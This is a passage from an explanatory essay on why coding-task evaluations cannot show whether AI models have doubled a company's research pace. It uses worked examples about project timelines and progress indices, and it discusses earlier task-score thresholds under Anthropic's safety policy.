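The ten-week project shows why even the finest grading of tasks could not have placed Anthropic above or below its threshold. Suppose a second company has more computing power, so its experiments take one week instead of four and its projects take seven weeks instead of ten. If the same AI model cuts its coding from four weeks to half a week, its projects take three and a half weeks. The second company has doubled its pace, while the first has reached only about 1.5 times its old pace. Yet the model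 would score the same on any set of coding tasks at both companies.

An evaluator could try to correct for this by testing every stage of the research and weighting the results by how long each stage takes. The weights would soon be out of date, because people change how they work when a stage gets faster. They run experiments they would once have skipped, or try ten ideas where they used to try one. The company has to measure the pace of research directly to find out how these changes affect it.

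Tracking the pace of progress reveals a speedup only after a delay. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and each new model typically lands about 3 points above or below the trend. Three months after the pace doubles, the extra gain is 2.5 points, which is easy to mistake for one good model. After a year it is 10 points and hard to miss, but by then the company has been using the faster-improving models for a year.

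Task tests could fill part of that gap. Developers can run them before anyone has used a model for research, and a model that fails at basic research coding is unlikely to automate enough research to double anyone's pace. Anthropic's policy suggests adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. A task score could serve as one of these thresholds if the company had checked it against the speed-up from earlier models with similar scores.
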